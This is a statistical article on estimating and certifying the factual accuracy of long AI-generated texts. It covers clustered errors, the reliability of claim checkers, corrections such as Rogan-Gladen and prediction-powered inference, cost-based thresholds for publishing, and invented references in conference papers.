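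Tasks with a single correct long answer give clearer evidence that early errors lead to later ones. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, used such tasks, including matrix multiplication, so they needed no fallible checker. When they corrupted earlier parts of an answer, later errors became more common. The accuracy of the whole preceding answer mattered more than that of the nearest parts. Answer length had a separate effect, which levelled off. In such tasks, later parts may build on earlier ones, whereas a biography is closer to a list of separate facts.

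### The two studies disagree less than they seem to

The biography and Qwen3 studies report different measures. If neighboring claims have the same error rate, the correlation between their errors equals the difference between the two rates in Chakrabarti's table. That difference is 0.06 for the smallest Qwen3 model and 0.20 to 0.21 for the other three. The relative risk rises from 1.40 to 1.71 only because the larger models make fewer errors, so the same difference gives a larger ratio.

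The biography result looks stronger when converted from a correlation to a relative risk. With an error rate of 9%, a correlation of 0.1 means that a claim is false about 18% of the time after a false claim and 8% of the time after a true one, for a relative risk of about 2.2. This is higher than any in Chakrabarti's mixed responses. One study described its effect as weak and the other as a snowball, though their correlations differ only by a factor of about two.

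Several differences in design could explain the rest:

- Zhao and colleagues measured each error against the average for its own response, which removes differences between texts. The restriction to mixed responses removes them only partly, since a response with one error in 20 claims and a response with 15 are both mixed.
- GPT-4o got fewer than a tenth of its claims wrong, while 35% to 63% of the Qwen3 models' claims were unsupported.
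- The biographies all followed a familiar pattern, while the Qwen3 prompts covered many kinds of topic.

The way the models chose their words is a less likely explanation. The Qwen3 models sampled at random, while GPT-4o always took the most probable next word. When Chakrabarti made the Qwen3 models do the same on 32 prompts, the relative risk was still between 1.43 and 2.14.

Part of the correlation may also come from the extractor. If it splits one false sentence into three claims, the list contains three neighboring errors, but the writer made only one.

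### Differences between texts matter more

Correlation between errors in neighboring claims has little effect on the verdict for a long text. With a 5% error rate, a correlation of 0.1 between neighbors and no other dependence, 6.3% of 60-claim texts would be free of error, compared with 4.6% if errors were independent. Raising the correlation to 0.21 increases the share only to 8.8%. For the share to get near 39%, some texts must have a much lower error rate throughout than others.

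The evidence for such differences is fairly strong. In Min and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's biographies were far less accurate for obscure people than for famous ones. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested AI tools that answer questions from documents and found hallucinations in 12 of 40 responses. These flawed responses contained an average of four hallucinations for Gemini, three for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT. If errors were independent and left 70% of responses clean, a flawed response would contain about 1.2 on average. Some of the clustering reflects differences between the tools, but that alone could hardly produce an average of four.

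Chakrabarti's data allow a rough estimate of the size of these differences. Across responses on the 401 topics, the log-odds that a claim is supported had a standard deviation of 1.1 to 1.7, depending on the model. With a standard deviation of 1.2, a response one standard deviation worse than average has 3.3 times the odds of error on each claim. If a model with a 5% error rate had that same spread, the within-text correlation would be about 0.09 and about 27% of 60-claim texts would be free of error. The 27% is below the beta-binomial figure because the error rates are distributed differently here.

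The estimate applies results from weak models on a wide range of topics to a strong model. A publisher whose reports all cover similar companies would probably see less variation between texts and fewer error-free ones. Independence still looks like a poor assumption for a mixed collection of texts. The finding that errors barely propagate in biographies does not support this assumption, because the method removed the differences between texts before measuring propagation.

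### When the checker's errors cluster

A checker can make related mistakes even when the writer's errors are independent. It may rely on one bad source for several claims, or repeatedly misread the same kind of sentence.

False alarms are less harmful when they cluster, because they affect fewer texts. With a correlation of 0.1 between false alarms, the checker in the 60-claim example would raise at least one in about 61% of wholly true texts, compared with 95.4% if false alarms were independent.

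Clustered misses are more dangerous than independent ones. Suppose a text contains three false claims and the checker misses each one 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, the checker has a 27% chance of missing at least one claim and a 0.1% chance of missing all three. If it always catches or misses all three together, both chances are 10%. An editor who sees one flag may check the rest of the text more closely, but in the second case one in ten such texts gets no flags.

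*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, September 2026) measured this kind of clustering for answers to mathematics problems. The model Qwen2.5-1.5B answered each of 24,998 problems eight times, and simple rule-based checkers compared its answers with the known solutions. The correlation between a checker's errors on answers to the same problem was 0.530 (95% confidence interval 0.500 to 0.560).

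Xin used the correlation to calculate the design effect, a measure from survey research of how much information clustering destroys. For groups of k items with correlation ρ, it is

design effect = 1 + (k − 1) × ρ.

With eight answers and a correlation of 0.530, the design effect is 4.71, so the eight answers provide about as much information about the checker's error rate as 1.7 independent ones (8 / 4.71). The correlation was almost zero for answers with units, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots, which suggests the checkers failed repeatedly on particular kinds of notation.

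These figures should not be applied to factual reports, because eight answers to one problem have far more in common than 60 claims about different facts. Xin notes that the shared difficulty of the problem may explain part of the correlation. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent figure for the claims in a long factual text.

Asking the same checker again does not solve the problem. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), a statistical method that treated repeated judgments by the same model as independent underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings, typically by 31 percentage points. On one of the two benchmarks, its uncertainty intervals were about twelve times narrower than those of a beta-binomial model that allowed for correlation.

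Independent checker errors can also hide clustering in the writer's errors. If the checker in the 60-claim example labelled the data and made its mistakes independently, the measured correlation would be about 41% of the true one, so a measured correlation of 0.1 would mean a true one of about 0.24. Clustered checker errors would instead raise the measured correlation, so automatic labels alone cannot show how independent the writer's errors are.

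### What each rule can still promise

Clustering of errors within texts doesn't change the average share of supported claims, but it makes that average a less precise estimate of a model's reliability. At a correlation of 0.1, the design effect for 60-claim texts is 6.9, which raises the margin of error from 100 such texts from about half a percentage point to 1.4 points. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* warns against estimating the chance of an error-free text by dividing the number of claims by the design effect and treating the result as the number of independent claims. In the 60-claim example, this shortcut would give 64% instead of 39%.

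Bonferroni and Holm remain valid under any dependence as long as each individual test is valid, though they are stricter than necessary if errors cluster. If a system uses earlier results to choose what to check next, the error limit has to hold after any sequence of results, and a good average on a fixed test set does not guarantee that.

**The all-or-nothing test** also keeps its guarantee, and in the same example it would pass 39% of wholly true texts instead of 4.6%.

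Calibration on whole answers remains valid when errors cluster because it uses only one number per answer. Clustering also makes it less sensitive to answer length. If the threshold is set so that a false claim survives in 10% of 10-claim answers, one survives in 25% of 60-claim answers when the surviving errors have a correlation of 0.1, compared with 47% when they are independent.

Calibrating on single claims needs more care, because several known false claims may come from the same text and add less information than the same number from different texts. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) examines how such clustering affects a threshold's real error rate, and mentions hierarchical methods for grouped data.

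**Multiplying the claim scores** can make a long text look much worse than it is if errors cluster.

### Dobriban's counterexample to Benjamini-Hochberg

The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee requires independence or a form of positive dependence. When test scores follow bell curves, one-sided tests, which count only high scores as evidence, meet this condition if no correlation is negative. For about twenty years, many statisticians believed the procedure was also safe with any correlations for two-sided tests, which count extreme scores in either direction.

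*The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) proves that the procedure can exceed its target false discovery rate when test scores are dependent. GPT-5.6 Pro found the proof, and Dobriban checked it. In the counterexample, a hidden factor pushes the scores for true null hypotheses one way and the scores for false ones the other way. With a target of 1%, the false discovery rate exceeds 1.04% once there are enough tests. In simulations, the rate was 1.036% with 20,000 tests, but not clearly different from 1% with 5,000 or 10,000.

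Lei (2026) showed in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* that the failure can be larger. With a target of 5%, the false discovery rate can reach about 6.3% for two-sided tests and 8.1% for one-sided tests. For small enough targets, the worst-case rate can exceed any fixed multiple of the target.

Lei's one-sided example is more relevant here than Dobriban's result, which does not apply directly because certifying claims is a one-sided task. The example requires the scores of false claims to rise together while those of true claims fall. This could happen if a search returns an unreliable page that repeats the text's errors and contradicts its true claims.

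Neither result should worry a publisher much when few claims are false. Benjamini and Yekutieli's bound, which holds under any dependence, is the target times the share of claims that are false times 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, where n is the number of claims. For 60 claims, 5% of them false, and a 5% target, the bound is 0.05 × 0.05 × 4.68, or 1.2%. Dependence alone can't push the rate above 5% unless more than 21% of the claims are false, provided each p-value is valid.

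The theory for much larger numbers of tests is still developing. *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure* (Shang and Guo, 2026) proved in November that the false discovery rate does not keep growing with the number of tests if correlations fade quickly enough with distance. In the cases calculated with a 5% target, the bound for 10,000 tests is 3 to 16 times the target, so it offers little practical help with a text of 60 claims.

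### The measurement that would settle it

The most direct test is to count error-free texts. A publisher could take 50 reports of about 60 claims each, written by the model it uses, and have people label all 3,000 claims. If 5% are false, we would expect about two error-free reports if errors were independent and about 19 if they had a correlation of 0.1, so even this small sample would clearly distinguish the two cases. Min and colleagues' biographies already have human labels for every claim and would allow a first estimate, though for much older models.

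Researchers could find out why errors cluster by having the model write two separate reports on each subject. If errors are as strongly correlated between two reports on the same subject as they are within one report, the difficulty of the subject explains the clustering. If the correlation is stronger within a report, errors may be spreading from one claim to another. Planting a false claim that later claims depend on, such as the wrong profession, would test for this directly.

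Running the checker on the same reports would show how its own mistakes cluster. Its false alarms and misses need separate estimates, because false alarms affect how many sound reports it rejects, while misses affect how many bad reports pass with no flags. Only about 150 of the 3,000 claims would be false, so estimating the misses precisely would require a larger sample or extra reports known to contain errors.

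## How far the claim checker can be trusted

No rule for combining checks can detect an error that the checker scores the same as a true claim. A strict rule can still meet its guarantee with a poor checker, but only by discarding most of the text.

Suppose a checker accepts 81.9% of true claims and 22.8% of false ones, about the same as the best public system in November 2026. In the 60-claim example, where 5% of claims are false, a claim that passes has a 1.4% chance of being false. That chance would have to be at most 0.085% for 60 passing claims to have a 95% chance of all being true. Requiring every claim to pass four such checks would get it that low if the checks' errors were independent, but only 45% of true claims would pass all four.

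### Checkers in late 2026

Those rates come from LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark of 29,320 claims in eleven datasets. Each claim has a source document and a human label. A checker's balanced accuracy on a dataset is the average of the share of supported claims it accepts and the share of unsupported claims it flags. The benchmark score is the mean balanced accuracy over the eleven datasets. About 78% of the claims are supported, so a checker that accepted every claim would be right on about 78% of them but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

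Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that their system, which asks models from three providers questions about each claim, scored 79.51. No published average was higher on 15 November. But a single model, nimble-v4-max, scored 79.45, which is within the system's 95% interval of 78.47 to 80.53. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore, but they froze the system before the test and released its answer for every claim.

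The average hides large differences between datasets:

| Dataset | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven (mean) | 81.9% | 77.2% | 79.5% |
| RAGTruth | 84.9% | 90.8% | 87.8% |
| AggreFact-CNN | 95.0% | 57.9% | 76.5% |
| ExpertQA | 60.5% | 59.5% | 60.0% |

Each claim in AggreFact-CNN is a whole news summary, and a flawed summary often has only one wrong detail. GauntletScore flagged 33 of the 57 flawed summaries, while one of its models used alone flagged 21. On ExpertQA, a set of long answers to experts' questions, the leading systems all score between 59.0 and 60.6, not far above guessing.

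At GauntletScore's average rates, the 60-claim text would get about 12.6 flags, of which 2.3 (18%) would be correct. The chance of missing at least one false claim would be 50%, compared with 26% for the checker in the example.

LLM-AggreFact supplies the evidence, so it doesn't test whether a checker can find it. EAVer, the system from Zheng and colleagues, has to search for evidence. It marked 35.9% of false claims as supported on human-labelled answers and 41.6% on its other test set. Without search, Claude Opus 4.8 marked 42.1% and 68.8% as supported on the same two sets. Even at the 35.9% rate, there is a 66% chance that the checker would mark at least one false claim in the 60-claim text as supported.

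### Finding the evidence and reading it

A checker can fail because it searches badly or because it misreads good evidence. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* by giving a small Qwen model the same 293 claims under two conditions. The model searched either small collections built from the annotators' own evidence or the full collections, which included a complete copy of Wikipedia for two of the three datasets.

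With the small collections, the system made 62 errors on claims for which the annotators had recorded evidence. In 56 of them, the model had been given all of that evidence. Four were technical failures, and in the other two the system had found the evidence but dropped part of it before passing it to the model.

The most common error was to return "not enough information" when the evidence settled the claim. This happened for 34 claims, and the model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those cases the model itself returned "not enough information", and in the other 18 the system's safeguards replaced the model's verdict with it. In one case, the model's reasoning correctly rejected the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions, but its verdict was "supported". A safeguard found no passage to back that verdict and changed it to "not enough information".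 A claim about revenue going to states wrongly triggered another safeguard, meant for reported speech, which treated "states" as a verb. On the 100 real-world claims in the test, the safeguards reduced correct verdicts from 71 to 65.

With the full collections, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points across the datasets. Nearly all of the loss on Wikipedia claims came from those the annotators had labelled "not enough information". Once the model could find pages on the same subject, it usually gave a firm answer to these claims, and it got only 14 of the 65 right, down from 49. Systems that searched repeatedly used up to ten times as many model calls without recovering the loss.

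Pavlíček and colleagues used all 293 claims while developing the system, so the exact figures may not carry over to new claims. The results still suggest that a publisher should check whether the system had the right evidence before paying for more searches. Undecided claims also need their own category, because a system that counts them as unsupported will flag true claims that it failed to resolve.

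### From wrong claims to wrong rankings

Two checkers with nearly the same balanced accuracy can give opposite impressions of a model. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared five checkers with human labels. One test used six models' summaries of media interviews. On this dataset, GPT-4-turbo had a balanced accuracy of 68.5% and MiniCheck-RoBERTa 68.8%. The table shows the results for one of the six models.

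| | Human labels | GPT-4-turbo | MiniCheck-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims unsupported | 19.2% | 6.3% | 31.4% |
| Summaries with an unsupported claim | 49.0% | 19.2% | 78.8% |

GPT-4-turbo underestimates the share of unsupported claims by 12.9 points and the share of flawed summaries by 29.8 points. The error is larger for summaries because a single unsupported claim makes a summary flawed, and if the checker misses that one claim, it passes the whole summary. MiniCheck-RoBERTa overestimates the share of flawed summaries because it only has to flag one supported claim by mistake for a sound summary to count as flawed.

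This also affected the ranking of the six models. This model had the highest share of flawed summaries by the human labels but the lowest by GPT-4-turbo's. The next-highest share by the human labels was 41.9%, so chance may explain part of the reversal.

Across the datasets with at least six models, GPT-4-turbo got 26% of the pairs of models wrong and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B got 20% wrong. In each of these errors, the checker either found a statistically clear difference where the human labels showed none or missed one that they did show. No checker reversed a difference that was clear in the human labels.

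Godbole and Jia also used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, to measure how well the rankings agreed. GPT-4-turbo averaged 0.84 when they ranked models by claims and 0.82 when they ranked by whole responses. For Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, the average rose from 0.67 to 0.78. Judging whole responses can therefore make the estimated error rate much worse without making the ranking worse.

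The checkers relied heavily on how much wording a claim shared with its source. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied most of their words from the source. They also rejected many supported claims that paraphrased it. So a report that copies a sentence and changes one number is especially likely to pass.

### The cardiology audit

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* describes a checker's mistakes in more detail, because the researchers reviewed every claim it flagged on the first pass. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory, 100 of them about patients described in published case reports. GPT-4.1-mini split the answers into claims and compared each general claim with five passages from European cardiology guidelines.

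The study had four test arms, which differed in how they divided the guidelines into passages and how they narrowed the search. The researchers ran each arm three times, and within a run all four arms checked the same claims. Together they produced 606 flags, counting repeated flags of the same claim:

| Result of the review | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucination: the claim contradicts the guideline | 284 | 47% |
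| Checker error: the claim agrees with the guideline | 235 | 39% |
| Correct according to another source | 50 | 8% |
| Follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

Depending on the arm, 44.7% to 50.6% of flags were true hallucinations. Counting every flag as a hallucination would have given about twice the actual number.

This is largely because few claims were wrong, as in the 60-claim example. The checker caught 284 wrong claims and accepted an estimated 452 others, which implies that about 5% of all claims were wrong, the same share as in that example. It caught roughly 39% of the wrong claims and wrongly flagged about 2% of the rest. The estimate of 452 is very uncertain, so the share caught could be anywhere from 23% to 75%.

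The 606 flags concerned 160 distinct claims. Those flagged in all four arms were the most likely to be hallucinations:

| Arms that flagged the claim | Distinct claims | True hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 13 (26.0%) |
| 2 | 35 | 8 (22.9%) |
| 3 | 20 | 7 (35.0%) |
| 4 | 55 | 31 (56.4%) |

A flag raised by two arms was no more reliable than a flag raised by one. Even among the claims that all four arms flagged, 18 were checker errors. All the arms used the same model to judge the claims, so they could all misread a claim in the same way.

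A single run of the process flagged 36% to 41% of the 59 distinct hallucinations, and three runs together flagged 71% to 80%. However, each run appears to have started from a newly written answer, so some of the hallucinations a run missed may not have been in its answer. These percentages also leave out hallucinations that no run flagged.

The system then rewrote the flagged claims, which fixed 38 of the 59 hallucinations. But of 75 distinct claims that the checker had wrongly flagged, rewriting made 15 false. The final answers still contained 49 flagged claims that were real errors, and rewriting had introduced 17 of them.

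The study reports that 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, but this counts only errors that the checker flagged. The checker accepted about seven claims per answer, and an estimated 3.2% of those were wrong. If these errors were independent, about one answer in five would contain at least one. A single physician confirmed the flagged errors and reviewed the sample of accepted claims, so a second reviewer might change these figures.

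### The Rogan-Gladen correction

A publisher who knows how often the checker errs can adjust the share of claims it flags to estimate the share that are false. Rogan and Gladen published the standard formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The formula uses the test's sensitivity, here the share of false claims that the checker flags, and its specificity, the share of true claims that it lets through.

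If q is the true share of false claims and f is the share flagged, then

f = sensitivity × q + (1 − specificity) × (1 − q).

The first term counts the false claims caught and the second counts the false alarms. Solving for q gives

q = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the 60-claim example, sensitivity is 0.90, specificity is 0.95 and 5% of claims are false. The expected flagged share is 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0925, or 9.25%. The correction recovers the true share:

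(0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0425 / 0.85 = 0.05.

This works well for an average over many texts. If the error rates are known and errors are independent, the estimate from 100 such texts would usually fall within about 0.9 percentage points of 5%.

The formula works badly for a single text. If a 60-claim text has nine flags, the formula gives an estimate of seven false claims, but it can't identify them because it uses only the number of flags. With three flags the estimate is zero, and with two it is −2% of the claims. A 60-claim text with exactly three false claims gets 5.55 flags on average, but the number of flags varies so much that the corrected count has a standard deviation of about two claims.

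### When the checker flags too little

The correction is no help if the checker flags nothing. When f is zero, the formula gives zero or a negative number for any checker that is better than chance. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders, along with the automated check on its conversations. In one batch of 100 conversations, the check reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

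The model that judged a set of 220 conversations wrote a note about a suspected fault in 125 of them, but the system that decided whether each conversation passed never used those notes. Measuring only the model's accuracy would not have revealed this, so a publisher needs to test the whole system that produces the verdict.

If a check with low sensitivity does flag something, the corrected rate can be much higher than the flagged rate. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the check flags 10% of cases and has a sensitivity of 20%. The true rate would be 50% if specificity were perfect, and 33% if it were 95%. They treat these results as rough because they had not measured specificity and had estimated sensitivity by counting recurring types of defect.

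A calibration set with few errors causes a similar problem. Godbole and Jia tested the same correction on summaries of news articles. When they calibrated it on answers from GPT-3.5-turbo, the model with the fewest errors, the average mistake in the other models' estimated error rates rose from 4.5 to 65.6 percentage points. The calibration set had too few unsupported claims to measure how often the checker caught them. Choosing the flagging threshold so that the checker flagged the same share of claims as the human labellers did reduced the average mistake to 2.3 points.

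The denominator of the formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for a useless one, and the smaller it is, the more errors in the inputs distort the result. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that J can depend on which model wrote the answers. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, J was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Using the same calibration for both models could make the less accurate one look clearly better. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring J separately for each model before comparing them.

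### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the flagged share without estimating sensitivity or specificity. It compares flags with human labels on a sample and subtracts the average difference:

estimated false share = share flagged in all texts − (share flagged in the sample − share false in the sample).

Suppose the checker flags 9.25% of 6,000 claims, and people label another 400. Of those 400, the checker flags 37 and people find 20 false. The estimated share of false claims is 9.25% − (37 − 20) / 400 = 5%.

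In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that this estimate varies less than the Rogan-Gladen one in large samples. A refinement called PPI++ also adjusts the weight given to the checker's results. The table applies the paper's formulas to the example, assuming that errors are independent.

| Method | Standard error of the estimated 5% |
|---|---|
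| Rogan-Gladen | 1.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.2 points |
| The 400 human labels alone | 1.1 points |
| PPI++ | 0.9 points |

With so few false claims, the first two methods do slightly worse than ignoring the checker. PPI++ does better, but the 6,000 automated checks reduce the standard error by only about a fifth. Like Rogan-Gladen, all these methods estimate an average and cannot identify which claims in a report are wrong.

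### Whose labels the guarantee depends on

Every calibration method treats its labels as the truth. Conformal factuality guarantees that a chosen share of answers will contain nothing the labeller would mark as false, so if a language model supplied the labels, the guarantee is relative to that model's labels rather than to human judgment.

*Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026) describes a method that has such a guarantee and was calibrated on labels from GPT-4o and other automatic sources. An audit suggested that these labels missed about a third of unsupported claims, so the share of answers with no unsupported claims may be lower than reported.

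The effect depends on which errors the labels miss. Suppose the target is for 90% of answers to contain no false claims. If the labels miss a third of false claims regardless of their scores, about 15% of answers would contain one, instead of 10%. The share would be higher if the missed claims tended to get high scores, which is likely when similar models do the labelling and the scoring.

Random mistakes in the labels are less dangerous because they usually make the threshold stricter, as in the experiments by Atabuzzaman and colleagues. *SCOPE* (2026) found the same for models that judge which of two answers is better. Randomly flipping up to 20% of the calibration labels never pushed the error rate above its 10% limit, but at 20%, many versions of the system gave almost no judgments.

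Human labels contain mistakes, which makes checkers look worse than they are. The checker built by Huang and colleagues disagreed with 36 of 200 labels in Factcheck-Bench, the source of one of the datasets in LLM-AggreFact. Their own inspection suggested that 32 of the 36 involved a problem with the label or an ambiguous claim. They also had experts relabel 30 disputed claims without seeing either answer, and the experts agreed with the checker on 28. But reviewing only disagreements can make a checker look better than it is, because it leaves out the claims that the checker and the original label both got wrong.

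Some claims have no clear answer. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), reviewers examined benchmark examples that an automatic screen had flagged as doubtful, and classed 159 as ambiguous and 68 as mistakes by the checker. Scores near 80 on such benchmarks therefore reflect problems in the labels as well as in the checkers.

### Second opinions

Checking a claim again is the main remedy, and it works best if the second checker makes different mistakes. Suppose the 60-claim example had a second, independent checker with the same error rates. If the system flags a claim only when both checkers mark it false, 94% of flags are correct, up from 49% with one checker, but the system misses 19% of false claims instead of 10%. If it flags a claim when either checker marks it false, it misses only 1%, but false alarms nearly double.

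Real checkers are less independent than that. In the cardiology study, GPT-5.4 reviewed all 606 flags and confirmed 234 of the 284 true hallucinations, but also 113 of the 235 checker errors. Keeping only the flags it confirmed would raise the share of true hallucinations from 47% to 61%. GPT-5.4 objected to only 3.7% of a sample of claims that the first checker had accepted. If it had objected equally rarely to the claims that the first checker had wrongly flagged, the share would have been about 95%. The two models tended to misjudge the same claims, which is the kind of correlation the previous section described.

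A second checker can also help locate missed errors. The physician reviewed all 11 accepted claims that GPT-5.4 disputed and found 3 errors. The physician also reviewed 89 of the other accepted claims, less than a third of them, and found 2 errors. If the unreviewed claims have the same error rate as those 89, reviewing only the disputed claims would find about a third of the missed errors. This estimate is rough because the physician found so few errors.

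Using models from different companies helped GauntletScore only slightly. Hobbs and Hinson found that it scored 1.7 and 2.2 points higher than two of its models did alone. On a sample, it scored 0.4 points higher than the third, which could be chance. Agreement between models was more useful for picking out claims that are safe to accept. When the first two models both found a claim supported with high confidence, they were right 98.7% of the time, but this covered only a fifth of the claims.

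Some claims seem to be hard for most models. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models the same evidence for 215 claims that the annotators considered settled. For 26 of these claims, at least seven models ended up with "not enough information". An eleventh model probably wouldn't help much with these claims, so a person should check them.

### How much labelling would settle it

The labelled claims used to measure the checker's error rates have to come from the publisher's own reports, because those rates vary so much between subjects and writers. People should label a random sample of accepted claims as well as the flagged ones, without seeing the checker's answers. Labelling only the flagged claims shows how many are false alarms, but not how many errors the checker missed.

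The number of claims people need to check by hand depends on what the publisher wants to guarantee. If they check 300 randomly chosen claims that the checker accepted and find no errors, the publisher can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of accepted claims are wrong. If errors are independent, a 1% error rate would still give a text with 60 accepted claims a 45% chance of containing an error. Under the same assumption, supporting a 95% chance that all 60 are true would require checking about 3,500 accepted claims and finding no errors.

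If the checker misses 10% of false claims, the 150 or so false claims in the 50 reports suggested in the previous section would let us estimate its miss rate to within about five percentage points.

The human labels used to test a claim checker must also have a lower error rate than the one being promised for the checked claims. *Calibration Is Not Verification* compared GPT-5.1's labels with human labels on 200 claims and reviewed the 37 on which they differed. The review corrected 7 of the human labels, so at least 3.5% of the 200 had been wrong. That is about 40 times the 0.085% error rate per claim that a 60-claim text would need for a 95% chance of being wholly true. Measuring an error rate that small would require at least two people to label each claim and settle their disagreements.

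## Choosing a rule and a threshold for a given use

The 5% limits in the examples so far are conventions. A publisher can instead derive a limit from what each kind of mistake costs.

### The threshold for a single claim

Let p be the probability that a claim is false, H the harm if a reader relies on it when it is false, and C the cost of leaving it out. Keeping the claim has an expected cost of p × H, and dropping it costs C. The publisher should therefore keep it if

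p × H < C, or p < C / H.

The threshold is 5% if a false claim does 20 times as much harm as a missing one, and 1% if it does 100 times as much. The severity weights discussed earlier can supply the values of H.

This version counts the full cost of dropping a claim even if the claim was false. If the publisher loses something only by dropping a true claim, the expected cost of dropping is (1 − p) × C, and the threshold becomes C / (C + H). When H is 20 times C, the threshold is 4.8% instead of 5%, so the distinction matters only when the two costs are close.

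In the 60-claim example, an unflagged claim has a 0.55% chance of being false and a flagged one has a 49% chance. Deleting only the flagged claims is therefore the right policy when H is between about 2 and 181 times C. If H is below that range, as it is for a trivial background detail, even a flagged claim is worth keeping. If H is above it, as it might be for a drug dose, even an unflagged claim is too risky to publish unless a person checks it.

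### Accept, reject or send to a person

For a whole text, let P be the probability that it is unfit for its purpose, however the publisher defines that. Accepting an unfit text costs L, rejecting any text costs B, and having a person review it costs R. If the reviewer always reaches the right answer and rejects the unfit texts, the expected costs are:

- Accept: P × L
- Reject: B
- Review: R + P × B

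Accepting is cheaper than reviewing if P is below R / (L − B), and rejecting is cheaper than reviewing if P is above 1 − R / B. With L = 100, B = 20 and R = 4, the publisher should accept a text if P is below 5%, reject it if P is above 80%, and send everything in between to a person. If a review cost more than 16, the publisher should never use one, and should accept texts with P below 20% and reject the rest.

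In the 60-claim example, the publisher could apply this by counting a text as unfit if more than three of its claims (5%) are false. A text with three flags has a 4.7% chance of being unfit, rising to 13% with four flags, 76% with nine and 84% with ten. The publisher would accept texts with up to three flags (18% of all texts), review those with four to nine (77%) and reject those with ten or more (5%). People would still have to review most texts because only about half of the checker's flags are right.

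Under a stricter definition, where a single false claim makes a text unfit, the chance that a text is unfit is 28% with no flags, 63% with one and 81% with two. With the same costs, the publisher would then accept nothing outright, review about 2% of texts and reject the other 98%. Anyone who finds that unreasonable probably thinks one ordinary false claim costs less than the figure for L implies.

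### Four rules applied to the same texts

The next table compares four simpler rules on the same 60-claim texts, again assuming all errors are independent. Under each rule, texts that pass are published.

| Rule | Texts published | Wholly true texts published | Texts with three false claims published | Published texts with no false claim | False claims per published text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
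| No check | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4.6% | 3.0 |
| No flags allowed | 0.3% | 4.6% | 0.005% | 72% | 0.33 |
| At least 95% supported | 18% | 65% | 10% | 16% | 1.5 |
| At most six flags | 68% | 97% | 73% | 6.6% | 2.4 |
| Delete the flagged claims | 100% | 100%, each losing 3 claims on average | 100%, after deletions | 74% | 0.30 |

If all the texts have the same number of claims, setting a minimum share of unflagged claims is equivalent to setting a maximum number of flags. For a text with 60 claims, a 95% minimum allows three flags and a 90% minimum allows six.

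The rule allows up to six flags so that it rejects no more than 5% of wholly true texts. A wholly true text gets three false alarms on average. Rejecting texts with six or more flags would reject 7.9% of the wholly true ones, while rejecting at seven or more rejects 3.0%. With a limit this high, the rule catches only 27% of texts with three false claims, but it catches 82% of those with six and 99.9% of those with ten.

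Only about 0.3% of texts pass the no-flags rule, and 28% of those still contain a false claim. Deleting the flagged claims instead keeps every text and leaves 74% of them free of error, slightly more than the 72% under the no-flags rule. When errors are independent, a clean result on 59 claims gives no information about the 60th, so rejecting a whole text because of one flag has no advantage over removing the flagged claim.

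This comparison changes if the writer's errors cluster within texts. With a within-text correlation of 0.1 and a checker that still errs independently, about 1.9% of texts would get no flags, and 96% of those would be free of error. Deletion would leave 79% of texts free of error. A text with no flags is then probably one of the writer's better ones, so the no-flags rule makes sense for a publisher who needs a few very reliable texts from a large and uneven collection.

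It is often best to have a person check every flagged claim. In the example, this takes 5.6 checks per text instead of 60. It leaves as few errors in the published texts as deleting every flagged claim would, without losing any true claims.

### Suspect references in conference papers

Academic conferences have had to choose a rule and a threshold for invented references, which language models sometimes produce when they help write a paper. Whether a cited work exists is easier to check than most claims, so invented references are an easy test for these rules.

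In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from 2024 and 2025 at three conferences linked to the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The median paper had 39 references. Their software checked only references that mentioned an ACL venue or the preprint server arXiv, and marked a reference as suspect if no title in the databases was at least 90% similar to the cited title. It marked 4,104 references in 2,950 papers. The researchers then searched for the suspect works by hand, and stopped checking a paper once they had confirmed one invented reference in it.

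| Suspect references in the paper | Papers | Papers confirmed to contain an invented reference | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 123 | 5.5% |
| 2 | 526 | 76 | 14.4% |
| 3 | 91 | 37 | 40.7% |
| 4 | 28 | 17 | 60.7% |
| 5 to 8 | 39 | 32 | 82.1% |
| 9 or more | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Total | 2,950 | 295 | 10.0% |

The software marked only 0.55% of all references as suspect, but one paper in six had at least one. If a conference had automatically rejected every paper with a suspect reference, it would have rejected 2,950 papers, and the researchers confirmed no invented reference in 2,655 of them.

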